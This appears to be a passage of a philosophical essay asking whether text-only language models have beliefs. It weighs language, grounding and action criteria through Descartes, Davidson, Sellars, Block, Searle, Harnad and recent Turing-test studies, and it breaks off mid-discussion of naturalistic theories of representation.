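# Whether language models have beliefs: language without perception or bodily action

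## Two opposite cases and three kinds of criterion

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and they answer questions, explain and argue in fluent prose. Philosophers disagree about whether this involves belief, in the sense in which a person believes that it is raining. Much of the disagreement comes from an older debate about animals, which perceive and act but do not speak. Some philosophers, most influentially Donald Davidson, concluded that animals have no beliefs because they have no language. A model trained only on text is the opposite case, because it has language but no senses or body.

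Few people now use a system that fits this description exactly. The leading models of late 2026 take in images as well as text, and they work as agents that run code, search the web and operate other software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) surveys these agentic abilities. The text-only model is a limiting case, worth studying because it isolates language. If such a model has beliefs, then learning from text can be enough for belief. Otherwise, the next question is whether a camera or tools would supply what is missing.

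### What it is to believe something

A belief is a state of taking something to be so, and it can be true or false. Philosophers use the word for ordinary states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples of believing that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. The word implies neither doubt nor solemn conviction. People can also believe something without thinking about it, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is in France.

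Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, such as believing, wanting or doubting that it will rain. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. Belief differs from the other attitudes in what counts as a mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. If the day stays dry, someone who believed it would rain was mistaken, but someone who only wanted rain was not.

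Attributing a belief to someone brings further commitments. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, sort these by what causes the belief, what the belief causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. In their example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Evidence normally produces such a belief and can remove it, so if a flatmate tells Sydney the beer is gone, she should stop believing it is there. The belief disposes her to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it were true. She can also use it as a premise and infer that she doesn't need to go to the shop.

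These commitments are predictions, and they can fail. If Sydney wants a beer and walks past the fridge to the shop, we stop attributing the belief to her or look for something else she believes or wants. A single act seldom settles whether someone has a belief, because beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry.

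Philosophers disagree about what lies behind the pattern. Most accept that believing something involves having a representation of it in the mind, stored and ready for use. Others hold that the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is fundamental, whatever goes on inside. A few think that nobody has beliefs and that the concept should be discarded, like phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning released. We can set this last view aside when deciding about a language model, since it implies that the dog and the reader have no beliefs either.

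The definition doesn't require a believer to resemble a human. According to an essay in Asterisk magazine, written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was new, any beliefs that model had would have to be very different from ours.

### How a language model comes to produce sentences

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next.

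In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of tokens. They adjust the weights so that the tokens that really do come next receive a higher probability. Van Duijn and colleagues write the quantity to be maximised as

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the network takes into account, and Θ stands for all the weights. Suppose that the network gave a probability of 0.9 to the token that in fact came next. That position adds about −0.1 to the sum (with natural logarithms). Had the network given it 0.01, the position would add about −4.6, and training would push the weights much harder.

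The formula scores the network on how well it predicts what the writer wrote, whether the writer was right, mistaken or joking. Keeping track of what a text describes can still help the network predict it. In a story where someone hides food in the left of two boxes, for example, the word "left" becomes more likely when a character goes to fetch the food.

To generate text, the network picks a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage, and repeats the process on the longer passage. Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps. Developers first train the model further on examples of requests with good responses. They then collect people's judgements about which of several responses is better, train a second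 model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model towards responses that score well. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a further method for mathematics and programming, in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones, so correctness plays some part in shaping the weights.

The training objective alone cannot settle whether a language model has beliefs; someone has to examine the trained model. One quick argument against belief is that the model learned in pretraining to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all it does, and a token predictor believes nothing. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out post-training, and it depends on the false assumption that the objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does. Natural selection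 favoured dogs that left more descendants, but dogs do more than leave descendants. Rejecting the argument does not show that models have beliefs.

Three types of system come up repeatedly in the debate:

- A text-only model is a language model trained on text alone, which takes in text and gives out text.
- A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or video.
- An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a model that runs in a loop: it chooses actions, such as using software or moving a robot, and receives their results.

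A harness, which is ordinary computer code around the model, runs the loop by composing the model's prompts, passing its commands to the tools and feeding the results back. The types overlap. An agent can work entirely through typed commands and replies, and a multimodal model can describe photographs without acting on anything. The field's terms are inconsistent. Van Duijn and colleagues themselves use "LLM", for large language model, sometimes for language-only systems and sometimes for systems that also process images and tool commands. Readers therefore have to check which kind of system a claim about what "language models" can or cannot believe concerns. The pure case is a text-only model that answers questions in a chat and has no tools.

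### The food in the left box

A dog watches a person put food into the left of two closed boxes. When the person lets go of the lead, the dog walks to the left box. A text-only model receives a typed account of the person putting food into the left of the two boxes. A user types "Where is the food?", and the model produces "The food is in the left box."

In everyday talk, most people would accept that the dog and the model both think the food is on the left. Both can also be wrong about where it is. If the person secretly kept the food in one hand, the dog walks to an empty box and the model's sentence is false. Philosophers who want more than everyday talk have proposed conditions that a believer must meet, and most of the conditions that matter for these two cases fall into three families.

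A language criterion requires a believer to have or use a language. A grounding criterion requires a belief to be connected in the right way to the things it is about. An action criterion requires a belief to guide what the system does in pursuit of goals.

The dog has no language, so it fails the language criterion. The model passes, at least if the criterion demands competent use, because it uses English well, can restate the answer in other words and can reply to follow-up questions about the boxes. The grounding criterion reverses these results. Light from the left box reached the dog's eyes, and perhaps the smell of the food reached its nose. The model has never encountered a box. It is connected to this one through the person who typed the account and, for the meanings of the words, through the many people who wrote the text it learned from.

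The dog also does better on the criterion of action, because it walks to the box and eats. Its walk is good evidence of a belief partly because we know what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that it is usually safe to guess that an animal is motivated by food, while researchers still dispute what drives a language model has, if any. The same paper points out that in pure conversation there is no firm line between what a model does and what it communicates. A dog that hesitated between the boxes would eventually go to one of them. But if a model answers "left" and two replies later answers "right", it takes no further action that would show which answer to take seriously.

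So at first sight the dog fails on language but passes on grounding and action, and the model does the reverse. People contest each of these verdicts. Some versions of the grounding criterion accept a connection that passes through other people's words, and some versions of the action criterion count writing a sentence as doing something. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that most current theories of belief leave room for believers that speak no language, which is a problem for the language criterion. The criteria still conflict, and this explains why the ordinary concept of belief helps so little. An adult human perceives the food, goes to it and can tell you where it is. While the three came together, people could use the word "belief" without deciding which of them it depended on.

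### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes had already considered speech and action together in 1637. In part V of the *Discourse on the Method*, he describes animal bodies as very complex machines and claims that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, we could not tell it from the real animal. But he argues that two tests would let us tell a machine in human shape from a real human.

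The speech test requires appropriate replies. Descartes grants that a machine could utter words, even words that suit what happens to it. It might ask what you want when you touch it in one place, and cry out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he cannot conceive of a machine that could arrange words in enough different ways to answer the sense of whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. The competence test requires the same range in conduct. A machine might do some things as well as we do, or better, as a clock keeps time more exactly than any person. But it would fail at other things, and these failures would show that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and without understanding.

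Descartes rests both expectations on one argument. In Massey's translation in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, he says reason is a "universal instrument" that is useful in every situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular disposition for each action. He concludes that it is "morally" impossible for a machine to have enough of these dispositions to cope with everything in life. "Morally impossible" then meant impossible for all practical purposes.

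He then applies both tests to animals and finds that they fail. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but give no sign of thinking what they say. People born deaf and mute, by contrast, invent signs to make themselves understood, so passing the speech test does not require a voice, and typed text would presumably be enough. On the competence test, he gives no weight to an animal's skill at some tasks when it shows no skill at others. By that standard, the dog's walk to the left box proves little. An action criterion for belief is far more lenient. It requires only that a particular state guide particular conduct, so a dog can meet it while being helpless at almost everything else.

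A text-only model passes the speech test, or comes close enough to challenge Descartes's argument. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that large language models appear to do what Descartes declared inconceivable, and Millière and Buckner open their survey with the same passage. The model has no result on the competence test. Descartes's machine has a human body, so it can always attempt a task, and he detects its lack of understanding by watching it fail. A system without limbs or tools can't make the attempt, so it never fails in this way. His argument also gives no way to interpret a split result. Both tests are supposed to detect the same faculty, so he had no reason to expect anything to pass one and have no result on the other. He also reasons only from failure, concluding that a machine that fails lacks reason, and the passage contains no rule for a machine that succeeds.

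Descartes's view could be extended in two ways. If reason is universal, and speech on any topic displays it, then the model has reason and lacks only a body to use it with, much like a paralysed person. Or one could require both tests, so that nothing has shown understanding until it has acted competently in the world as well as replied to remarks. Nothing in the *Discourse* favours one reading over the other.

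Descartes's argument is harder to apply to language models because of how they produce appropriate speech. He considered two explanations for such speech, a rational soul or a separate mechanism for every reply, and rejected the second because it would require too many mechanisms. The philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine of that second kind, which holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a gigantic database of all possible exchanges. Language models instead compute every reply with a single set of weights. They memorise some passages, as Millière and Buckner report, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. We could conclude either that a machine can have reason or that appropriate speech never required it.

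Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, urge caution about the first. Fluent language used to be good evidence of a mind because, in practice, only people produced it, but language models now produce it too. The paper compares the impression of a mind behind the words to seeing faces in clouds, but adds that attributing mental states to an artificial system need not always be a mistake.

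In 1950, Alan Turing described a case closer to that of language models. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, so the machine needs no body and only has to reply. The interrogator can use language to test many abilities at once. Current models reliably pass short, controlled versions of the game. But Turing offered it as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, and he did not claim that passing it was logically sufficient for thought.

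## Applying the criteria based on language

The claim that belief requires language can be read in two ways. On one reading, a believer must be able to form sentences, draw inferences from them and reply to other people's. On the other, which was Davidson's, a believer must have learned to mean something by its words through dealings with other speakers and with the things they talk about. A dog meets neither requirement. A text-only model does well on the first but lacks the history that the second requires, so whether it meets the language criterion depends largely on which reading one adopts.

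### Thinking something and having the thought

In "Thoughtless Brutes", a lecture from the early 1970s, Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and former student of Ludwig Wittgenstein, considered a dog that has chased a cat and stands barking under a tree. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but not that it has the thought that the cat is up the tree. Österman's *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* explains that the second description would imply that the dog frames a proposition.

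The distinction let Malcolm agree with Descartes that animals lack thoughts without denying them a mental life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, which draws on Malcolm here, Descartes seems to have meant occurrent thoughts, the kind that someone entertains or is suddenly struck by. Malcolm makes language a condition for having thoughts but not for having beliefs, since an animal could lack occurrent thoughts and still believe things, as a sleeping person does.

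Malcolm judges belief by behaviour. In a later passage that Österman quotes, he writes that we can say a cat watching a mouse hole believes that a mouse may come out. He holds that this belief is nothing other than the cat's behaviour in those circumstances, not a hidden source of it. He treats an infant reaching for its milk bottle the same way, except that the infant's behaviour will gradually give rise to words and sentences and the cat's will not.

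On this account, the dog that walks to the left box thinks the food is there. The text-only model can put the proposition into words, so the account does not rule out its having the thought. But the model does nothing equivalent to the dog's walking or the cat's watching. Taken literally, Malcolm's distinction therefore leaves room for a system that has thoughts but no beliefs. He had no reason to consider such a system, because in people sentences develop out of behaviour. He also treats language as necessary but not sufficient for having thoughts, since Descartes's parrots pronounce words without framing a proposition.

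### What the Turing test results measure

Turing's imitation game applies a stricter standard of competence, because the machine has to reply to whatever the interrogator types. The best-known positive result comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator questioned a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses simple rules to turn a user's remarks into questions, in about 23% of its games, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

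Interrogators might identify the machine more easily in a longer conversation. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and only one interrogator chose wrongly in 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo. They suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes, but GPT-4-Turbo was also much older than the models available when they published the 2026 version of their paper. They report that in a 15-minute version of Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators correctly identified the newer GPT-5 in only 41% of games.

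Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, and their games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail because its training data contained much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the result doesn't rule out a modest ability to tell the model from a human. Still, it makes it hard to argue that people will recognize a current model as long as they have time to talk to it.

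However, the scores are poor evidence about belief. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%. The weights were the same in both conditions, and an instruction to sound like a young introvert who uses slang is unlikely to have given the model beliefs it otherwise lacked. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

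Playing the game also requires the machine to make false statements. One Finnish judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves, which a model can answer only by inventing a childhood. Such an answer gives no reason to think that the model believes it. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model could produce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. This failure need not show that the model lacks beliefs about climbing, since a person who has never been afraid on a rock face can still believe that ropes sometimes break.

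The test therefore adds little in the case of the two boxes. It can show that a person would have replied "The food is in the left box", but we already knew that and were asking whether the model believes it.

### Meaning from relations between words

A common reason for that doubt is that the model's words may mean nothing to the model. One answer comes from conceptual-role views, on which a word has its meaning because of its conceptual role. The conceptual role of a word or concept is its place in a network of inferences to and from others. To understand "box" is, roughly, to be ready to infer that boxes have insides, that they open, and that things put into them stay there until taken out.

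Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply the idea to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argue that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because a network learns much about how concepts relate to each other by learning to predict text. They add that if meaning lies in the relations between a system's internal states, one has to examine those relations to find out whether a model has a given concept.

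A model with the right concepts should infer from the typed account of the boxes that the right box does not contain the food and that the left box is not empty. If the person carries the left box into the kitchen, the model should infer that the food is now in the kitchen. It should withdraw all these conclusions if it learns that the person palmed the food. Current models draw such inferences easily. So if the inferential roles inside the model match those in its replies, "The food is in the left box" means for the model much of what it means for us.

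This gives the model content, but a belief requires more than content. A novelist who writes that the food is in the left box understands the sentence but does not believe it. Words also keep their conceptual role in a lie, a joke or an exam question. If Piantadosi and Hill's argument works, it removes the objection that the model lacks the content needed for belief, but it leaves open whether the model takes anything to be true.

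The word "left" raises another difficulty. A model can learn from text that most people are right-handed, that the heart lies on the left and that English runs from left to right. In a mirror image of our world, people would use "left" for the side we call right. Since everything there would be reversed, they would write exactly the sentences we write, and a model trained on their text would learn exactly the same inferences. So the inferences can't be what makes "left" mean left. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they deny that meaning consists in reference. But whether a belief about the left box is true depends on which box it is about, so crediting the model with a true belief requires something besides the network to determine which side "left" refers to.

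### Why Davidson ties belief to speech

Davidson held that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has beliefs. He argued that a believer must grasp that it could be mistaken, which requires the idea of a truth that does not depend on what it thinks. Marcia Cavell explains in the introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that, in his view, only creatures that communicate with others can have this idea.

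Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point with two monkeys of a kind that screams and climbs a tree at the sight of a lion. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a wrong response. A monkey living alone might make the same error and suffer for it, but Davidson thought it could never regard it as an error. He used the term "triangulation" for two creatures responding to the same thing and to each other's responses.

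If the dog finds the left box empty, it may try the right one. On Davidson's view, it has then changed its behaviour without recognising that it had believed something false. The model seems better able to recognise such a mistake. When a user reveals that the person kept the food in one hand, the model can reply that its earlier answer was wrong, explain how the mistake came about and add that the dog made it too. Davidson's essay "Turing's Test", first published in 1990, shows that he would still not have counted the model as having beliefs, even though it can do this and regularly interprets speech.

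### Davidson's essay on Turing's test

Davidson agrees with Turing that it doesn't matter what a thinker is made of. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon, Davidson would still regard the friend as a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. He also accepts that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the thing. But he objects that Turing lets the interpreter observe too little.

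He first simplifies the game by having the interrogator question a single object and decide whether it is thinking. He thinks the comparison with a person was a distraction, because tricks can fool even a shrewd judge for a while and because something might think and yet be easy to tell apart from a human.

We can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing any particular thing they think, because we can see that they are a person. The interrogator at the terminal has only the object's words, and so can tell that it thinks only by telling what it means by them. Davidson grants that replies in perfect English that show knowledge of the world could not be an accident, and that thought must be responsible for them. But the thought may belong to somebody else, such as a programmer who understands English and might have set up purely formal connections between words, which the object then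 operates without meaning anything. The conversation would not reveal this, because the interrogator cannot observe how the object's words connect with things and events.

So Davidson brings the object into view, where the interrogator can watch it deal with its surroundings and see whether what it says depends on things they can both notice. The object's body now matters, because the object has to respond to many of the same features of the world as the interrogator does.

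Even saying the right word when an object appears may not be enough to mean something by it. A computer with a camera could be programmed to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into range. When a person says this at the right moments, we assume they learned to by meeting dogs, but we can't assume this of the computer. To show why the past matters, Davidson borrows an argument from Hilary Putnam. In it, someone learns the word "dog" among creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs, which Davidson calls cogs. On meeting a real dog, this person says "dog" just as we would, but their word applies to cogs, so they have made a mistake. Two speakers can therefore have the same dispositions now and mean different things because of their histories. Davidson concludes that a computer with no experience of dogs cannot mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means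 anything at all.

In the last step, Davidson holds that an object without the right history has no thoughts, not merely that the interrogator lacks the information to detect them. He says so outright in a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", where lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denies that it has thoughts, because it has no history of interacting with anything.

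He was writing about computers that people programmed by hand, and some of what he wrote fits language models badly. A language model learns the connections between words from text, so the thought responsible for its replies would have to be that of millions of writers rather than a programmer's. He also complained that a computer that gives the departure time of an Alitalia flight from Turin does not know what we learn from its answer, because it does not know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. On his view, a system needs a great many beliefs to have even one. A language model has the background that the timetable computer lacked. He also mentioned in passing that corresponding with people is one way of getting to know them, and language models correspond with people constantly.

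But Davidson also requires that, in the basic cases, a speaker has learned words by dealing with the things themselves. A text-only model has no such cases, because it learned even "box", "dog" and "left" from other words. Whether its words could inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text falls under the grounding criteria. Cansu Akoğlan, in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (2024), an article in Turkish on Davidson's views about machine intelligence, also finds that language models do not overcome his objection.

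The best-known language criterion therefore excludes text-only models because they lack contact with things, a reason one would expect from a grounding criterion. A reader who follows Davidson in denying beliefs to dogs cannot then attribute them to a model because it uses language so well. Davidson did allow that a machine could think if it resembled a person physically in important ways and had a suitable history.

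### Kuczynski's reply

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts the premise about causal history but rejects Davidson's conclusion. He agrees that nobody can think about Plato or water without some causal connection to them. A machine without such connections would, as he puts it, be shooting a blank when it said "Plato was wise". But he argues that lacking them deprives the machine of some concepts and leaves open whether it can think.

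Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat that has never encountered anything outside its vat. It can still dream, and dreaming is a kind of thinking. It can also grasp what Kuczynski calls existential propositions, which are about there being something of a certain kind rather than about any particular thing, for example that a four-legged creature is moving about. He thinks the brain can have the concept of a leg without contact with legs, because a leg is whatever does a certain job for a creature, and one can know what the job is without having encountered a leg. The brain would be no worse at mathematics than an identical brain in a body.

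If he is right, the model might believe that a box with food in it is somewhere to the left of another box, even if it can't believe anything about this particular box. That belief would be thinner than the dog owner's, but it could still be true or false.

His reply has two weaknesses as a defence of language models, though he did not intend it as one. (He agrees with Davidson that behaving like a thinker does not make a machine one, and leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.) First, we readily suppose that a brain in a vat dreams because it is a human brain, and human brains dream. We have no similar reason to presume that a language model thinks. Second, he argues that if it turns out that nothing can grasp a proposition without causal ties to its surroundings, we should stop defining intelligence by the handling of propositions, since the brain in the vat is plainly not stupid.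 This may allow us to call a language model intelligent, but it does not help show that the model has beliefs, because a belief needs a proposition.

Davidson and Kuczynski have opposite intuitions about similar cases. Davidson says that his copy from the swamp has no thoughts, even though it has a complete human brain. Kuczynski finds it obvious that such a brain thinks. Neither gives an argument that should persuade someone who shares the other's intuition, but Kuczynski does show that inferring "it cannot think" from "it cannot think about dogs" needs a defence.

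### Sellars's three kinds of move

An account of language by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars helps specify what a text-only model has. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he compared speaking a language to playing a game with positions and moves. What he called a language-entry transition leads into the game from outside, as when someone sees the food go into the left box and says "The food is in the left box." An intra-linguistic move leads from one sentence to another, as when the speaker adds "So it isn't in the right one." A language-departure transition leads out of the game into action, as when the speaker says "I'll open the left box" and opens it.

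A text-only model can only move from words to other words about boxes. The typed account is already in language, so the person who typed it made the entry move. If anyone opens the box because of the model's answer, that person makes the departure move.

Sellars thought that all three kinds of move contribute to what ordinary words mean, so on his view the model has an incomplete grasp of "box". Still, the model is good at inference, which is what turns a noise into a statement. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red makes an entry move, but we don't credit it with a claim about colour, because it infers nothing from the squawk. It would not go on to say that the thing is coloured, or deny that it is green.

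Text is the one subject on which even a text-only model makes every kind of move. If a user misspells a word, the model can remark on it, which puts into words something the model has received. If the model says it will answer in French, it can then do so. User and model can respond to the same sentence and correct each other about it, which looks much like Davidson's triangle. Even here the model's access is peculiar, since it takes in tokens rather than letters. But someone who adopts a language criterion with Davidson's or Sellars's conditions should find "This sentence is in French" a better candidate for a belief than "The food is in the left box."

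### Two objections to competence

Ned Block's lookup-table machine is the standard objection to criteria that require only competence. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he imagines that programmers have supplied a machine with every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. It would pass any Turing test of that length, but Block says it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that the only intelligence it exhibits would be its programmers'.

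Nobody could build Block's machine. If a user could make any of a thousand remarks at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns could go in 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable. If it is, good conversation alone does not amount to intelligence, and it matters how the system arrives at its replies.

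The objection succeeds against anyone who treats passing Turing's test as sufficient for having beliefs. It does not refute conceptual-role views, at least in Piantadosi and Hill's version. Block's machine contains only a list of whole conversations, so it has no state corresponding to "box" that is related to a state corresponding to "inside". On that view, the machine therefore has no concepts, however well it talks. Language models do not work by lookup, so the example doesn't show that they lack beliefs, only that their conversation alone cannot prove that they have them.

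A later objection came from the study of the brain. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The two are separable in humans, since some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had mastered formal competence but that their functional competence was uneven. On that account, a model might write "The food is in the left box" in faultless English but lose track of the food once the boxes had changed places.

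That was a fair description of the models they studied, but it is now out of date. Later models, trained further on problems with answers that a computer can check, solve advanced mathematical problems, write and repair long programs, and follow objects through many moves in a story. This is roughly what the view of Mahowald and colleagues would lead us to expect, since they thought functional competence would require specialised training or extra components on top of next-token prediction. Their distinction is still a good reason not to infer reasoning from grammar, but it no longer supports the claim that models have the grammar and lack the reasoning.

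### The case from ordinary talk

Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have made this question harder than it is. Their *Going Whole Hog* (2025) starts from things any user can observe. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers that it is Paris. The book then argues that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. It also argues that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. It concludes that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and much else. On this reasoning, the model in the left-box example answered the question, so it knew where the food was and believed it was in the left box.

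Someone might accept that the model answered but deny that it knew the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we infer knowledge from answers whenever we set an exam, and that it would be special pleading to reject this inference only for machines. They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of knowledge, not that knowledge consists in answering questions, and this gives them a reply to Block. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility of an innocent man in the same position does not weaken that conclusion. A sceptic has to name some feature that language models lack and show that beliefs depend on it. Davidson tried to do this, and much of the book deals with such proposals.

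The weakest step is the observation that the model understood and answered, even though it looks the most innocent. To defend it, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We hardly ever mistake a tree for a speaker or a neighbour for an object without thoughts, and they estimate our accuracy at well above 99%. But in a footnote they raise the worry that we may instead be good at detecting people, and get minds right because people have them. In that case, our record with neighbours and trees is little evidence of how well we would judge a system that has language but is not a person.

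The Turing test results make the worry more pressing. People can't reliably tell which partner is human in typed conversation, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in nearly three games out of four. Cappelen and Dever point out that ELIZA never fooled anyone for long. In the best-known anecdote, a company vice-president who did not know he was typing to the program called the exchange ridiculous after four replies. But people could detect ELIZA because it ran out of things to say, which language models don't do.

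Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly chat with a system and take it to be intelligent, from incredulous judges, who probe it for the features they think intelligence requires. The two reach different verdicts on the same model, and on his view we learn more about the judge than about the machine from a verdict. Cappelen and Dever could answer that incredulous judges are applying a theory, whereas their own claim concerns what people simply observe. But to find out how reliable such observations are, we would need a range of systems, other than people, that can converse and that we already know either have or lack minds. ELIZA is almost the only such system everyone agrees about, and we are sure it has no mind largely because we know how it works.

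## Applying the criteria based on contact with the world

The text-only model is connected to the food in the left box only through other people's words. Davidson thought this was not enough for belief, and much of the later debate about grounding is about whether belief or meaning requires direct contact with things.

### The dictionary, the room and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its name in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990). He asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as codebreakers have worked out ancient scripts, but someone with no language could not, because each definition would lead only to more words and never to an actual horse. According to Harnad, this learner lacks a link from symbols to the things they stand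 for that doesn't depend on somebody else's interpretation.

Harnad thought the senses could supply it. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight can attach words to them, and can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". We could learn most of our words from descriptions like this, provided we learned some through the senses. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would provide the missing sensory part. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that a text-only model seems to face the same difficulty even though it is a neural network, because the vectors (lists of numbers) it computes with appear to capture only how pieces of text relate to each other.

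In the Chinese room thought experiment, from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book, written in English, for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

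The robot reply is that the room lacks understanding because it is isolated from the world, and that a computer inside a robot that could see and walk about would understand. Searle answers that anyone who says this has already conceded his main point, because they have added causal relations with the world to the program. He also denies that the addition would help, because he could sit inside the robot with his rule book and still only match shapes. Some of the characters he received would come from a camera, and some that he handed out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this. So giving the text-only model eyes would not answer Searle's objection to it. His critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, so we can infer little about the whole from his failure to understand Chinese, just as we can infer little about a person from the fact that no single brain cell understands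 English. Coelho Mollo and Millière set the room argument aside, partly because Searle never explains what understanding is.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two castaways on neighbouring islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey and usually concerns something outside language. The octopus has only the expressions, so on this definition it can't learn what they mean, and neither can a model that learns from text alone.

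Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it would not know what a coconut was. Language models answer such questions plausibly, so the argument has failed as a prediction about performance. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. The remaining question is whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even then.

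### Carrying information, using it and being wrong

People use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the relation that makes a representation be about something in the world, can solve Harnad's problem. Linking the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse does not solve the problem, because we can still ask what makes the image represent horses. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them about this but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

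Naturalistic theories of representation try to explain how an internal state can be about something without assuming anything that already has meaning. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, these theories have converged on two conditions. The information condition requires a state to carry information reliably about the thing it represents. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, so fire is more likely when there is smoke than when there is none. The use condition requires the system to use that information. A person who smells smoke and leaves the building is using it, but a chimney full of smoke does nothing with the information and so represents nothing.

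These conditions do not yet explain mistakes. Suppose a certain brain state makes a frog snap, and flies usually cause this state but bees sometimes do. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. A theory of belief has to allow for error, since beliefs can be false. The usual solution appeals to function. The mechanism survived natural selection because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and it malfunctions when a bee triggers it. Learning can also give a state a function, if the state persists because it contributes to success.

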